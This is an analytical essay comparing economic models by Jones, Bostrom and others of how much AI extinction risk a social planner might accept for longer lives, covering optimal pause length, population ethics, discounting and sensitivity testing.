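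Whether a pause can meet that bar depends on the initial risk from AI. If the risk is 20%, a year of research would have to remove one thirtieth of it. At 5% it would have to remove about a seventh, and at 1% it would have to remove 70%. People who agree on how many lives a pause would lose may therefore still disagree about whether to pause, because they differ on the size of the risk or on how much a year of research would achieve.

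The 0.7-point figure is also an upper estimate of the health loss from a pause, because it assumes AI would prevent every death. If AI halved death rates, the threshold in the constant-rate model would be about 0.35 points. It would be lower still if most of those who died during the pause were so old that medicine could have given them only a few more years.

### Safety research that comes in bursts

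Bostrom expects safety progress to speed up once developers have a system capable enough to launch, because researchers can then test that system and use it to help with their work. He calls this a "safety windfall". He expects progress to slow later, as researchers run out of easier problems.

In one of his schedules, research lowers the risk at a yearly rate of 70% for 3.6 months, 25% for the next year, 5% for five more years and 2% after that. A 20% risk would fall to 13.9% after 3.6 months, to 10.5% after 1.3 years and to 8.1% after 6.3 years.

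If the system is ready today, the best pause is 3.6 months at a 5% starting risk, 1.3 years at 20% or 50%, and 6.3 years at 80%. Each of these pauses ends when progress slows. The planner tends to launch then because the slowdown can make the yearly fall in risk too small to justify waiting longer. These results assume a 3% discount rate, life twice as good after AI, and the curve that gives less value to each further year.

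If the system is ten years away and research lowers the risk by 5% a year until then, much of the risk is gone before the pause begins. The best pause then shrinks to about five weeks for a risk that would be 5% today, 3.6 months for 20%, and 1.3 years for 50% or more.

Bostrom also lets the planner speed up development. Suppose the system is five years away, with 5% yearly progress until then. For a starting risk of 20% or 50%, the planner would skip the five years, then pause for 1.3 years with the finished system. At 80%, the planner would not speed up development. Bostrom summarizes his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". It depends on research going much faster once the system exists, which he assumes in the schedule rather than derives from the model.

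A pause also gives researchers time to test how risky the system is. In one version of the model, the planner doesn't know whether the starting risk is 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%, and considers each equally likely. Researchers run a test each time they have reduced the risk by another fifth, and the system's chance of failing each test equals its current risk. With the first schedule above, testing lengthens the average wait from 3.9 years to about 5.1 and lowers the average risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%. If research in the third period removes 10% of the risk a year instead of 5%, testing shortens the average wait from 6.3 years to 4.2 and slightly raises the average risk at launch. Testing leaves the planner better off in both cases, because it can base the launch date on the results, launching earlier when they are good.

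### Danger during the wait

The rule so far assumes the only extinction risk comes from the launch. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* weighs the launch against other dangers that threaten humanity in the meantime, and reports that risks of a few percent could surprisingly easily be a rational gamble for humanity. Bostrom summarises its rule as waiting until the proportional rate of safety improvement equals the background danger. The reasoning is the same as for ordinary deaths, but the yearly loss from waiting is much smaller, since most estimates put the chance of extinction from other causes far below 0.7% a year.

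Some of the danger during a pause may come from existing AI systems. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a model of how a laboratory should pace its work, separates the risk of advancing to more capable systems from the risk of having the present ones. A pause stops only the first risk, while the second declines only as the laboratory learns. In the now-or-later rule, a yearly extinction risk of w during the wait raises the bar by w × (1 − P). If existing systems carried a yearly risk of 0.5%, the bar at a 10% launch risk would rise by 0.45 points, nearly doubling the loss from a pause based on deaths per head.

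A badly run pause could even increase the launch risk. Bostrom mentions that work could move to less careful developers or secret military programmes, and that computing power could build up and cause a sudden jump in AI when the pause ends. A company acting alone can pause only while its lead lasts, which he puts at a few months. If a rival would then launch anyway, the company cannot choose the launch date for the whole world, and the value of f in the rule has to reflect what the rival will do.

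### Medical progress without advanced AI

Ordinary research may also lower death rates, perhaps with help from specialised AI that carries no extinction risk. That would reduce both what advanced AI adds in a now-or-never choice and the number of people who die while a planner waits.

If ordinary research would eventually achieve the same health gain, AI only brings it forward, so the tolerable extinction risk is lower. With r and m0 both at 1%, an AI that halves the death rate at once justifies a risk of 25% if medicine would otherwise never improve. If ordinary research would achieve the same halving in 50 years, the tolerable risk is 15.8%. It falls to 8.2% at 20 years and 4.5% at ten years.

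A lag after deployment shortens that head start. If AI takes ten years to halve the death rate and ordinary research takes 30, the tolerable risk is about 7%. The tolerable risk depends on both dates, and a large error in either can change it as much as misjudging the size of the gain.

To illustrate the second effect, Bostrom imagines people becoming confident that medicine will slow age-related decline by 90% within five years. Waiting 50 years for safer AI would then lead to about as many deaths as waiting less than ten years does now. Five years at the present death rate plus 45 years at a tenth of it is equivalent to 9.5 years at the present rate.

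He also calculates what happens if the death rate changes as soon as the system is ready. The table uses the first research schedule described above, with the system available today.

| Death rate during the wait | Discount rate | 5% risk today | 20% risk today | 50% risk today | 80% risk today |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 2.5% | 3% | 3.6 months | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 6.3 years |
| Doubles to 5% | 3% | 2.9 months | 6.6 months | 1.3 years | 2.6 years |
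| Falls to 0.07% | 3% | 4.9 months | 1.3 years | 6.3 years | 18.0 years |
| Falls to 0.07% | 1.5% | 1.3 years | 5.1 years | 14.9 years | 33.8 years |

Even if AI nearly ended ordinary deaths, the best pause would still be 1.3 years, given a 20% risk and a 3% discount rate. Bostrom's explanation is that most of the safety gains come early, and that a 3% discount rate already reduces the value of future years more than the chance of dying does. Nearly ending deaths lowers the sum of the discount rate and the death rate only from 5.5% to about 3.1%.

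In these scenarios medicine has already delivered the whole gain in lifespan, so the only remaining reason to launch is that life after AI is assumed to be twice as good. Without that improvement, the planner would never launch at any risk above zero. The short pauses in the table therefore depend on that assumption.

Bostrom thinks death rates are more likely to rise suddenly than to fall suddenly around the arrival of superintelligence. Near-superintelligent systems could spread the means to make biological weapons or help start a major war, while medical advances would still have to go through trials and rollout. He thinks major medical progress without superintelligence is more plausible if superintelligence is several decades away.

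DaystarEld, a commenter on the paper's online version, objected that Bostrom never estimates how likely such progress is. DaystarEld said that Bostrom models safety research in great detail but treats the main alternative way of saving people's lives as a side calculation. Another reader replied that the paper does model the effect of a medical breakthrough and finds that it lengthens the best delay. Both points are correct, but the reply doesn't answer the objection, because a planner who knows how a breakthrough would change the timing still doesn't know how much weight to give it in the main results.

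The calculation DaystarEld asked for is simple in the now-or-never case. Suppose AI would raise life expectancy to 1,400 years immediately, while ordinary medicine has some chance of doing the same 30 years from now and otherwise never changes the death rate.

| Chance of the breakthrough without advanced AI | Tolerable risk, no discounting | Tolerable risk, r = 3% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97.1% | 44.2% |
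| 10% | 92.6% | 43.3% |
| 25% | 85.7% | 42.0% |
| 50% | 74.2% | 39.9% |
| 100% | 51.3% | 35.7% |

Without discounting, a 10% chance of a breakthrough raises the average value of refusing AI from 40 years to 104, but the tolerable risk falls only a few points because 104 years is still small next to 1,400. A planner would need to be fairly confident of a breakthrough within a few decades before the result changed much. At a 3% discount rate, the chance matters less because the extra years all come at least 30 years from now, so the planner gives them little weight.

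In the comments, Bostrom wrote that progress in longevity medicine has been slow so far, though AI short of superintelligence might speed it up. He gave no probability. The expert forecast for slow AI progress doesn't provide one either, because it is a median, which is little help in estimating the chance of a breakthrough.

Readers also raised cryonics, the preservation of bodies or brains at very low temperatures in the hope of later revival. If it worked, many deaths during a pause would not be permanent, and waiting would do less harm. Bostrom sees a reasonable chance that present methods already preserve people well enough, but hardly anyone uses them. Unless far more people sign up, cryonics will make no difference for most of those who would die during a pause.

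## Deciding whose lives count and whether extinction is only many deaths

The timing rules count only people alive now, while Jones's now-or-never rule also counts everyone born later. The same fall in the death rate is worth more under his rule, partly because it leads to more people being born.

### How a lower death rate adds people

Jones fixes births as a share of the population, so a lower death rate makes people live longer and the population grow faster. If births and deaths are both 1% a year, the population is constant without AI. Once AI halves the death rate, the population grows by 0.5% a year and doubles every 139 years. Each person also has twice as many children over a lifetime, about four per couple instead of two.

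A planner who counts only people alive today does not subtract births from the net discount rate r, so with births at 1% a year, r rises from 1% to 2%. The shortcut formula then gives a tolerable risk of 16.7% instead of 25% for halving the death rate. With 10% growth and a curvature of 2, the full formula gives 21.6% instead of 29.0%.

The size of this correction depends on the birth rate, which Jones never specifies because he needs only r for his results. If the birth rate were 2% a year, the 25% would fall to 12.5%.

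With a birth rate of 1%, halving the death rate raises the planner's total from 50 to 66.7 discounted years for each person now alive. Of the 16.7 added years, 6.7 go to people alive today, 3.3 to people who would have been born anyway, and 6.7, or two fifths of the gain, to people who would otherwise never have existed.

The next table varies what happens to births after AI cuts the death rate from 1% to 0.5%. It uses a 2% time discount rate and leaves out extra consumption.

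| Births after AI | Population after AI | Tolerable risk |
|---|---|---|
| Stay at 1% of the population (Jones) | Grows by 0.5% a year forever | 25% |
| Stay at the same number each year | Rises gradually until it has doubled | 16.7% |
| Fall to 0.5% of the population | Stays constant | 0% |
| Planner ignores all births | Does not matter | 16.7% |

The second and last rows agree because AI lengthens every life in the same proportion, whether the person is alive now or born later.

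In the third row, the planner sees no benefit even though everyone lives twice as long, because it adds up years of life regardless of who lives them. One life of 200 years is worth the same as two lives of 100 years, so the total doesn't change if longer lives come with proportionally fewer births. In this model, a fall in the death rate has exactly the same value as an equal rise in the birth rate.

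Some planners would not count population size. In their calculations, Growiec and Prettner measure welfare by its average in each year, an approach they call Millian, after John Stuart Mill. They say their results also hold for a planner who adds up everyone's welfare, if the discount rate is adjusted and AI does not change population growth. Jones's assumption that AI halves the death rate does not meet the second condition.

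*The Paradox of Doom* includes a parameter that runs from 0, for a planner who cares only about the average, to 1, for one who cares about the total. Under the assumptions in the first row of the table, the tolerable risk is 25% multiplied by this parameter, so a planner halfway between the two would accept a 12.5% risk.

### Does a fixed number of births settle the matter?

Jones answered the worry about population growth with his example of fixed births and lifespans. Without discounting, that example justified an extinction risk of up to 50%.

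Suppose 100 million people are born each year. If they live 100 years, 10 billion people are alive at any time, and if they live 200 years, 20 billion are. The additional 10 billion are all people who would have died if lives lasted only 100 years. The check therefore shows that longer lives can justify a large risk even if AI causes no extra births.

It doesn't justify the 25%, however, because that figure does include extra births. The 50% also depends on no discounting. With a 2% discount rate for time, doubling a fixed lifespan from 100 to 200 years justifies a risk of 11.9%.

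The check also doesn't separate the value of longer lives from the value of a larger population, because lifespan and population double together. If births fell to 50 million a year, the population would stay at 10 billion and Jones's planner would accept no risk. A planner who cared about average welfare in each year would accept no risk even with 100 million births a year. Someone who thinks a 200-year life is better than two 100-year lives needs a different welfare function, one that judges each life as a whole.

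### When AI changes population growth directly

A blogger's 2024 reworking of Jones's model lets AI change births as well as deaths, on the grounds that a technology able to double lifespans could probably change births too. The reworking combines births and deaths into a single population growth rate, which AI raises from 1% to 2% a year. Population would grow even faster if AI systems counted as people. Two versions of the reworking also give each additional person less weight as the population grows.

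| Version of the model | Tolerable risk |
|---|---|
| Jones's original | 30% |
| AI raises population growth from 1% to 2% | 52% |
| Same, with a logarithmic value of population | 36% |
| Same, with a more sharply curved value of population | 8% |

The increase from 30% to 52% comes from assuming faster population growth. Halving a 1% death rate adds half a percentage point to population growth, while this version adds a full point. If every person counts equally, the tolerable risk rises linearly with population growth, reaching 100% when growth equals the discount rate for time. The blogger considered such risks suicidal and turned to the logarithm, which gamblers use in the Kelly criterion, a rule for sizing bets to avoid ruin.

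The 8% comes from a curve that is almost flat at today's population, so faster growth adds almost nothing. The remainder is close to the 7.1% Jones found for infinite consumption with no health gain.

The logarithmic version has a problem with units. The logarithm of population is zero at one person if population is counted in individuals, but at one billion people if it is counted in billions. Extinction is also valued at zero, so the choice of unit determines how large a loss extinction would be.

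In a simplified version without consumption and with a 3% discount rate for time, raising population growth from 1% to 2% justifies a 50% risk if today's population is set to 1. The justified risk falls to 12% if the population is counted in billions, and to 1.4% if it is counted in individual people. The 36% is therefore no more reliable than the choice of starting value.

None of these versions measures the benefit of living longer. The results would be the same if AI raised births instead and left lifespans unchanged.

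Houlden's *‘The AI Dilemma’* derives a related rule from Jones's simpler model, in which AI carries a yearly extinction risk for as long as it runs. If the population grows while the AI is running, the planner subtracts the population growth rate from the extinction risk. With a 1% yearly risk and 0.5% population growth, the planner acts as if the risk were 0.5%. If curvature is 2 and the economy grows at 10%, the planner then runs the AI for 11 years instead of four and a half, and the total extinction risk rises from about 4% to 10%.

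If population growth matches the yearly risk, the planner never has a reason to stop. After a century with both at 1%, humanity has a 37% chance of still existing, with 2.7 times as many people if it does. The expected population is unchanged, so the planner sees no loss to weigh against higher consumption. Houlden points out that expected-value reasoning also favours accepting an endless series of coin flips, each of which either causes extinction or slightly more than doubles total welfare. Humanity would have less than a one in a thousand chance of surviving ten flips.

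### Are ordinary deaths and extinction in the same units?

Jones bases his "same units" claim on each person's chance of survival. With a yearly death rate of m and a yearly extinction risk of δ, the chance of surviving T years is e^(−(δ+m)T), which depends only on the sum of the two rates. An AI that cut the death rate from 1% to 0.5% but added a 0.5% yearly extinction risk would leave each person's chance of survival unchanged.

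But at the end of his paper, he points out that his planner treats the death of 10% of the population as equivalent to a 10% chance that everyone dies. He acknowledges that many people think extinction is worse, and that this could lower the tolerable risk.

*The Paradox of Doom* explains that the equivalence between the two risks holds for purely selfish people, because it makes no difference to them whether they die alone or with everyone else. It does not hold for people who also care about their descendants, because births can replace people who die one at a time, but nobody is left to have children after extinction. For a family line that stays the same size, individual deaths drop out of the discount rate and only the extinction risk remains.

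Jones's planner cares about future people but treats the risks as equivalent because the birth rate is fixed. If 10% of people died tomorrow, births would also be 10% lower in every later year, so humanity would never make up the loss.

If the number of births stayed the same instead, the equivalence would fail. With a 1% death rate, enough births to keep the population constant and a 2% discount rate for time, a 10% chance of extinction means an expected loss of 5 discounted years of life for each person now alive. The certain death of 10% of people means a loss of only 3.3. At a discount rate of 0.5%, the losses are 20 and 6.7, so the extinction risk is three times as bad.

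### The evolutionary argument

Growiec and Prettner add an argument from evolution. They quote a 2010 handbook chapter by the economists Robson and Samuelson, who found that evolution should make people more averse to risks that everyone shares than to equal risks that strike people separately.

Suppose that in one population, 10% of each generation die before having children, while in another, each generation has a 10% chance that everyone dies before having children. Survivors in both leave 1.2 children each. After 50 generations, each population's average size across all possible outcomes is 47 times its starting size. But the first population reaches that size reliably, while the second has a 99.5% chance of being extinct. The second population's average is high only because it would be enormous in the few cases where it survived.

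This may explain why extinction seems worse than the same expected number of separate deaths. It doesn't show that extinction is worse, since people need not care whether their genes survive. Anyone who wants humanity to continue has a reason to prefer the first population without appealing to evolution.

Growiec and Prettner suggest that any extra social weight on extinction would add to the discount rate. A higher discount rate lowers the risk that is tolerable in exchange for halving the death rate. But it also makes the distant future matter less, when most people who fear extinction want it to matter more. A separate term for what extinction would destroy seems to represent their concern better.

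### Adding the loss of future generations

Suppose the planner values humanity's future beyond the lives of people now alive at X, measured in years of life per living person. This future exists if AI succeeds and if nobody deploys it, but extinction destroys it. The tolerable risk becomes

δ* = (U1 − U0)/(U1 + X)

where U0 and U1 are the years that people alive today can expect without AI and after it succeeds. The first column of the table gives X as a multiple of U0.

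| Value of humanity's future | 40 years left become 60 | 40 years left become 1,400 | 40 years left become 1,400, r = 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.3% | 97.1% | 44.2% |
| Same as remaining lives of people alive today | 20.0% | 94.4% | 28.3% |
| 10 times as much | 4.3% | 75.6% | 6.7% |
| 100 times as much | 0.5% | 25.2% | 0.8% |

Without discounting, a gain of 1,400 years still justifies a high risk of extinction if the planner has a moderate concern for the future, but smaller or discounted gains do not. A planner who values humanity's future at ten times the remaining lives of everyone alive would accept only a 4.3% risk for 20 extra years.

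The calculation assumes that successful AI would make no difference to future generations. If AI were the only way to lengthen their lives, they would gain too, and the tolerable risk would fall less or not at all. If AI also protected humanity from war or pandemics, the planner should add that benefit to U1.

### The bet restated as killing

Bostrom's models use the probability that AI kills everyone, but he notes in a footnote that this could more generally be the expected share of humanity that dies at launch. In his simplest model, a 97% chance of extinction therefore counts the same as the certain death of 97% of people. The surviving 3% would live for 1,400 years, an average of 42 years across the whole original population, which is slightly more than the 40 years people have left now.

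One critic turned this into an objection. Almost everyone would be horrified by a plan to kill 97% of humanity so that the rest could live for 1,400 years, even if the survivors were chosen at random or families were kept together. Yet anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should find Bostrom's gamble worse, because the survivors of the killing could have descendants. The critic concluded that people should accept the gamble only if they are purely selfish or would also accept the killing.

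Bostrom replied that the simplest model only identifies when launching AI raises life expectancy, and that he never meant it to show that a 97% risk is acceptable. For example, it leaves out how benefits are distributed and the falling value of added years. He also argued that killing people could be morally different from allowing technology to progress, even if the outcomes were equally good. He added that a lottery would give everyone an equal chance but extremely unequal lives, which matters to some egalitarians.

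The critic answered that the objection also applies to Bostrom's later models, at whatever risk remains on the recommended launch date. If the risk starts at 50% and research removes 5% of the remaining risk each year, the best time to launch in the basic timing model is after about nine years, when the risk is 32%. People alive today could then expect 774 years of life on average. Waiting 60 years would cut the risk to 2.3%, but in the model 78% of them would die before the launch, and the average would fall to about 336 years. A planner who cares about future generations could easily prefer the longer wait.

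The objection's comparison with mass killing holds if the killing is wrong because of the number of deaths, but not if it is wrong because some people are deliberately killed to benefit others, since everyone in the gamble faces the same risk and stands to gain. Bostrom's replies therefore weaken the comparison, but they don't address future generations, which his models deliberately leave out.

### The case against counting only existing people

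Another reader of Bostrom's paper objected that the existing-people view would have led earlier generations to gamble everything on tiny chances of immortality. In the simplest model, a generation with 40 years left should indeed have bet humanity's survival on a 3% chance of living for 1,400 years. If earlier generations had been offered such bets and taken them, humanity would probably be extinct by now.

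Bostrom answered that he would not defend the existing-people view as correct. He sees it as one part of a more plausible moral outlook, or one group in a "moral parliament", where different ethical theories each have a vote. He also thinks that real political decisions are based on even narrower concerns, since voters give little weight to people abroad or distant generations. Voters' behavior does not justify giving those people little weight.

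Haggstrom finds the limitation harder to excuse because Bostrom's earlier work helped found longtermism. He argues that the disclaimers let Bostrom promote a fast launch while denying that he recommends one. He also holds Bostrom responsible for publishing the case for people alive today first and leaving future generations for later.

He also doubts that the models reflect what people want. He suspects that most people, if asked what risk of an AI catastrophe they would accept for a life of 1,000 years, would reject even 1% and find the question bizarre. He offers no survey to support this, but people can reasonably care about things that a count of healthy years leaves out, such as the survival of their culture or the lives of future grandchildren.

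Bostrom discusses concern for others, but only among people now alive. Grandparents may want a later launch for the sake of their grandchildren, while the grandchildren may want an earlier one to save their grandparents. He thinks these wishes might roughly cancel out. A wish for humanity to continue has no opposing wish to offset it.

Haggstrom's other complaint is that Bostrom never mentions consent. A heart patient chooses whether to have surgery, but most people will have no say in whether a company launches a superintelligence. Haggstrom would require a solid majority of the world's population to agree. Bostrom replied in the comments that one can analyse the consequences of a choice without deciding who should make it, just as a patient can use advice about the odds. This is a fair defence of doing the calculation, but it also means that nobody may impose a risk of, for example, 30%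 on others just because the calculation shows it to be tolerable.

The people who decide may also accept more risk than the public would. Growiec and Prettner expect a few political leaders or heads of AI laboratories to make the choice, and think these people's public lives suggest an unusually low aversion to existential risk. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* adds that people who care only about their own survival should take larger gambles than would be rational for humanity.

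### Who gains most from a lower death rate

Even among people alive today, the tolerable risk varies widely. The table assumes that, without AI, each person lives for exactly the number of years given. Successful AI either adds 20 years or gives everyone a life expectancy of 1,400 years, whatever their age or health.

| Years left without AI | 20 more years | 1,400 years | 1,400 years, r = 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
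| 60 | 25.0% | 95.7% | 14.5% |
| 40 | 33.3% | 97.1% | 28.5% |
| 10 | 66.7% | 99.3% | 73.5% |
| 2 | 90.9% | 99.9% | 94.0% |

People who are old or seriously ill have less to lose, so they can justify more risk. Without discounting, age hardly matters, because a life of 1,400 years is far longer than anyone can expect to live now, but at a 3% discount rate it matters a great deal, because the years a young person can already expect are worth most of what AI could offer.

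The differences are even larger when the choice is whether to delay AI. Suppose the extinction risk is 10%, successful AI gives everyone 1,400 years of life, and nobody discounts the future. Americans aged 15 to 24 have a yearly death rate of about 0.06%, slightly lower than the 0.07% they would have after AI, so a one-year delay is worthwhile for them even if that year's research doesn't reduce the risk. For those aged 55 to 64, whose death rate is 0.84%, the delay is worthwhile only if the research cuts the risk by at least about 0.7 percentage points.

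People aged 85 and over have a death rate of 12.8%, so they would do better with an immediate launch at a 10% risk than with a perfectly safe launch a year later. No single launch date suits all three groups, so an average for everyone alive hides a conflict of interest.

### Giving priority to the worse off

Many social planners give extra weight to people who are badly off, a view called prioritarianism. Bostrom argues that this would usually favour an earlier launch, because the sick and the poor have less to lose if the launch goes wrong, and many of them may not live long enough to benefit from a safer, later one. He notes that people in poor countries have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries, even though poor countries have younger populations.

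How much it matters whose years count more depends on how much AI would lengthen life. In an example with two equally large groups, one has 10 years left to live and the other has 60. If AI would add 20 years to every life, a planner who counts all years equally accepts an extinction risk of up to 36.4%. Counting the older group's years twice raises this limit to 42.9%, and counting the younger group's years twice lowers it to 31.6%. If AI would instead leave everyone with 1,400 years to live, the limit is between 96.9% and 98.1% under all three weightings.

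It isn't obvious that the old deserve priority, because although they have fewer years left, they have already lived longer. Bostrom rejects using years already lived as the measure. In his example, two people aged 10 and 20 will both die at 30, but a single dose of a treatment would let one of them live to 50. He thinks it implausible that the 10-year-old has a stronger claim just for having lived less.

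He prefers to compare total lifespans. In rich countries, children can expect to benefit from decades of medical progress, so on average they will live longer than people who are now about 80. Giving priority to people with shorter lives would therefore still favour an earlier launch there. In poor countries the result is less clear, because many children die young.

On the "full cup" view, by contrast, a life is largely complete at about 70. A failed launch could take away the years young people have left before that age, whereas someone aged 80 has little left to lose or gain. The view would therefore give priority to the young, and Bostrom accepts that this would make the best launch date significantly later.

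His argument for priority also assumes that new treatments reach the worst off soon after a successful launch. If poor countries had to wait 20 years for them, many of the people whose short lives justified launching sooner would die before they could benefit, but they would have faced the same extinction risk as everyone else.

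## Testing how the answer moves and reporting it

Anyone using these models has to choose a fall in the death rate, a discount rate and several other inputs, and readers will disagree with some of the choices. A modeller can show how much each disagreement matters by fixing a base case, changing one input at a time, changing several together, and then averaging over what remains uncertain.

Jones's 2023 inputs make a convenient base case. AI halves the death rate from 1% to 0.5% and raises growth from 2% to 10%, with a curvature of 2, a value of 6 for a year of life and a net discount rate of 1%. These inputs give a tolerable risk of 29.0%.

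### One input at a time

The table changes each input in turn and keeps the others at their base values.

| Input | Wide range | Tolerable risk | Narrower range | Tolerable risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in the death rate | None to complete | 4.9% to 53.0% | 25% to 75% | 17.0% to 41.0% |
| Net discount rate (r) | 3% to 0 | 17.8% to 52.1% | 2% to 0.5% | 21.6% to 36.6% |
| Curvature (γ) | 3 to 1.01 | 26.5% to 57.2% | 3 to 1.5 | 26.5% to 33.7% |
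| Value of a year of life (v) | 12 to 3 | 27.2% to 32.2% | 7.6 to 4.5 | 28.3% to 30.2% |
| Growth with AI | 10% to infinite | 29.0% to 30.4% | 5% to 10% | 28.0% to 29.0% |

Varying the fall in the death rate changes the result most, by 48 percentage points over the wide range and 24 over the narrower one. Varying growth hardly changes it over either range. The test should also vary two inputs that Jones held fixed. Raising the starting death rate from 0.75% to 2.5% increases the result from 25.4% to 40.0%, and delaying the health gain by 50 years lowers it to 15.5%.

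The order of the rows depends on the ranges chosen. If a modeller were confident that AI would prevent between 40% and 60% of ordinary deaths, the first row would run only from 24.2% to 33.8%, and the discount rate and curvature would both move the result more over their wide ranges. If the discount rate could be as low as −0.45%, the value Jones used for a planner who cares about the distant future, the second row would reach 91.2% and the discount rate would move the result most. Each end of a range therefore needs a reason. For example, Growiec and Prettner assumed no fall in death rates at all, and the narrower range for the value of a year comes from different ways of reading official figures.

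Another test, which doesn't require choosing ranges, is to fix the extinction risk and find what would make the planner refuse to deploy AI. At a 10% risk, the planner in the base case would refuse if AI cut the death rate by less than about 11% instead of 50%, if the health gain arrived about 90 years late, or if the net discount rate exceeded 9%. No increase in the value of a year of life or in curvature would be enough, nor would slower growth with AI as long as it stayed at 2% or more, because the tolerable risk would still be at least 25%. Whether to accept a 10% risk therefore depends mostly on how much AI cuts the death rate and how soon, unless someone holds an extreme view about discounting.

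### Several inputs together

Changing one input at a time can hide how inputs affect each other. At a 1% discount rate, moving from no medical gain to no ordinary death raises the tolerable risk by 48 percentage points. At 3%, the same change raises it by 24 points, from 5.7% to 29.8%. A modeller who tested only at 3% would therefore find the size of the fall in death rates half as important as a modeller who tested only at 1% would.

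Setting all five inputs to the cautious ends of their narrower ranges gives a tolerable risk of 9.6%, and setting them all to the opposite ends gives 57.5%. Both figures are well outside the results in the table's narrower-range columns. With the wide ranges, the lowest result is 1.3%, but there is no meaningful highest result, because total welfare is infinite and the formula breaks down if AI ends ordinary death and the planner doesn't discount. Neither assumption causes this alone, so only a test that changes both would reveal it.

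Sensitivity tests should vary the form of the model as well as its inputs. The blog post *Modifying Jones' “AI Dilemma” Model* got results from 8% to 52% by changing how AI affects population growth and how the planner values a larger population. That spread is almost as wide as the one from varying the medical gain, and changing the growth rate or the value of life would not have revealed it.

Extreme combinations are less likely than moderate ones, so a modeller also needs probabilities. In his 2025 paper on safety spending, Jones drew five inputs at random, each from its own range. The extinction risk without any safety spending ran from 0 to 2%, the share of it that spending could remove from 0 to 100%, and the time until the danger arrives from 5 to 20 years. He also varied how well spending works and the value of a life. The best level of spending averaged just over 8% of national income,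 about half the 15.8% he found at his baseline values, although most of those values are in the middle of their ranges.

His average summarises what planners would do if each knew the true inputs. A real planner has to choose before knowing them, and so needs a different average.

### Averaging over an uncertain health gain

Suppose AI will certainly raise growth to 10%, but there is only a one-in-five chance that it will also halve the death rate. The planner must decide before finding out. Total welfare is 458.0 if the health gain arrives and 341.7 if it doesn't, so the average is

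0.2 × 458.0 + 0.8 × 341.7 = 364.9

Without AI, total welfare is 325. The tolerable risk is 1 − 325/364.9, or 10.9%.

Averaging the two tolerable risks instead gives 9.7% (one fifth of 29.0% plus four fifths of 4.9%). Putting the average death rate of 0.9% into the formula also gives 9.7%. Both shortcuts understate the answer because a good outcome adds more to average welfare than to the tolerable risk, which can never exceed 100% however good life becomes.

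The error is small here but can be very large when the possible gain is large. Suppose people have 40 years left, and AI has a one-in-five chance of raising that to 1,400 years and otherwise adds nothing. Without discounting, they have an average of 312 years left if the launch succeeds, so the tolerable risk is 87.2%. Averaging the cutoffs instead gives 19.4%. At a 3% discount rate, the correct figure is 13.7% and the average of the cutoffs is 8.8%.

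The 87.2% comes almost entirely from the one-in-five chance of a very long life. Without that chance, the result in this example is zero, and a modeller who reports the 87.2% should report that too. Readers can then see that they need to judge how likely radical life extension is, and that there is very little evidence about it.

Averaging welfare works for uncertain facts, such as whether a treatment will succeed, but less well for disagreements about values. Suppose half of a committee favours no discounting and half favours 3%. Averaging their welfare totals in the base case gives a tolerable risk of 47.9%, much closer to the first group's 52.1% than to the second group's 17.8%. The first group has more influence only because it gives full weight to distant years, which makes its totals larger. Curvature raises a similar problem, since there is no natural way to convert welfare at one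 value of γ into welfare at another. It is better to report a separate result for each discount rate and each value of γ.

The planner can sometimes learn whether the health gain is real before deciding, perhaps by testing medical uses of less capable systems. If the extinction risk is 20%, a planner who must decide now would refuse to deploy AI, because the tolerable risk is only 10.9%. A planner who could find out first would deploy it in the one case in five where the gain is real. Being able to find out first is worth about 1.4 years of life at today's living standard for each person now alive, before subtracting any cost of waiting. Houlden similarly argues that a pause can be valuable because extinction is irreversible and waiting keeps the choice open while people learn more.

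### Large benefits and large risks may come together

The calculations so far assume that the extinction risk is the same whether or not AI transforms medicine. Jones doubted this in the introduction to his 2023 paper, where he wrote that the possibilities of very large gains and of extinction are correlated, because an AI powerful enough to bring the gains seems the most likely to cause extinction. He suggested the same in the SIEPR article.

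His 2025 paper gives a more concrete reason. A data centre full of AI systems as good as the best biochemists might help cure cancer, but someone could also use it to design a virus far deadlier than smallpox. The two tasks require overlapping skills, and an AI that could do neither would be safer but much less useful.

The link between extinction risk and how far AI cuts the death rate can reverse a decision even if the average risk stays the same. Suppose again that AI has a one-in-five chance of halving the death rate and that the average extinction risk is 10%. If the risk is 10% in both cases, deploying AI gives average welfare of 328.4, slightly better than the 325 without it. Now suppose the risk is 30% for an AI that can halve the death rate and 5% for one that can't. The average risk is still 10%, but extinction is now more likely in the cases where survival would be worth most.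 Average welfare falls to 323.8, so the planner should refuse to deploy AI.

The next table shows the highest average risk the planner would accept. In the last column, an AI that brings no health gain is also harmless.

| Possible health gain (one-in-five chance) | Risk unrelated to the gain | Risk only if AI can bring the gain |
|---|---|---|
| Death rate falls from 1% to 0.5%, base case | 10.9% | 8.7% |
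| 40 years left become 1,400, no discounting | 87.2% | 19.4% |
| 40 years left become 1,400, r = 3% | 13.7% | 8.8% |

The average risk in the last column can't exceed 20%, because only one AI in five is dangerous. In the second row, the planner would accept a 97% risk from an AI known to be capable of rejuvenation. But someone who treated the risk as independent of the one-in-five chance of rejuvenation would report a tolerable average of 87%, over four times the figure when the two are linked.

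In one of Growiec and Prettner's scenarios, the yearly extinction risk rises with consumption, so faster growth makes people richer but also makes extinction likely to come sooner. Humanity's expected lifespan after AI takes over is √(π/(2εg)), where g is growth with AI and ε measures how strongly consumption raises the risk. Quadrupling the growth rate halves that lifespan. When curvature is above 1, their planner accepts very little risk however fast the economy grows. This is partly because a year of life has a very high value in their model, so the scenario is more useful for showing how to model the link between growth and risk than for its figures.

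A large health benefit could also come with a low extinction risk. If researchers learn to control advanced AI reliably, people could safely use it for ambitious medical work. Nobody has measured which effect is stronger. A modeller can account for both by describing a few scenarios, such as weak AI, powerful AI that people can control and powerful AI that they can't, and giving each its own health gain, extinction risk and probability.

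### Four mistakes and how to spot them

One mistake is to call a doubled lifespan a halved death rate. The SIEPR article treats the two as the same, describing people living to 200 and then "cutting mortality in half". With real death rates, a halving justifies an extinction risk of about 10%, not 29%. A report that gives death rates but no life expectancies may be making this mistake, and converting the rates to years shows what the modeller is assuming.

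Another mistake is to use a now-or-never result to choose a launch date. A model that includes no rate of safety progress can't be used to choose one, because its answer stays the same even if researchers are about to make AI much safer. With Jones's death rates, the now-or-never comparison gave a tolerable risk of 25%, while the comparison of launch dates gave a launch once the risk was 4%.

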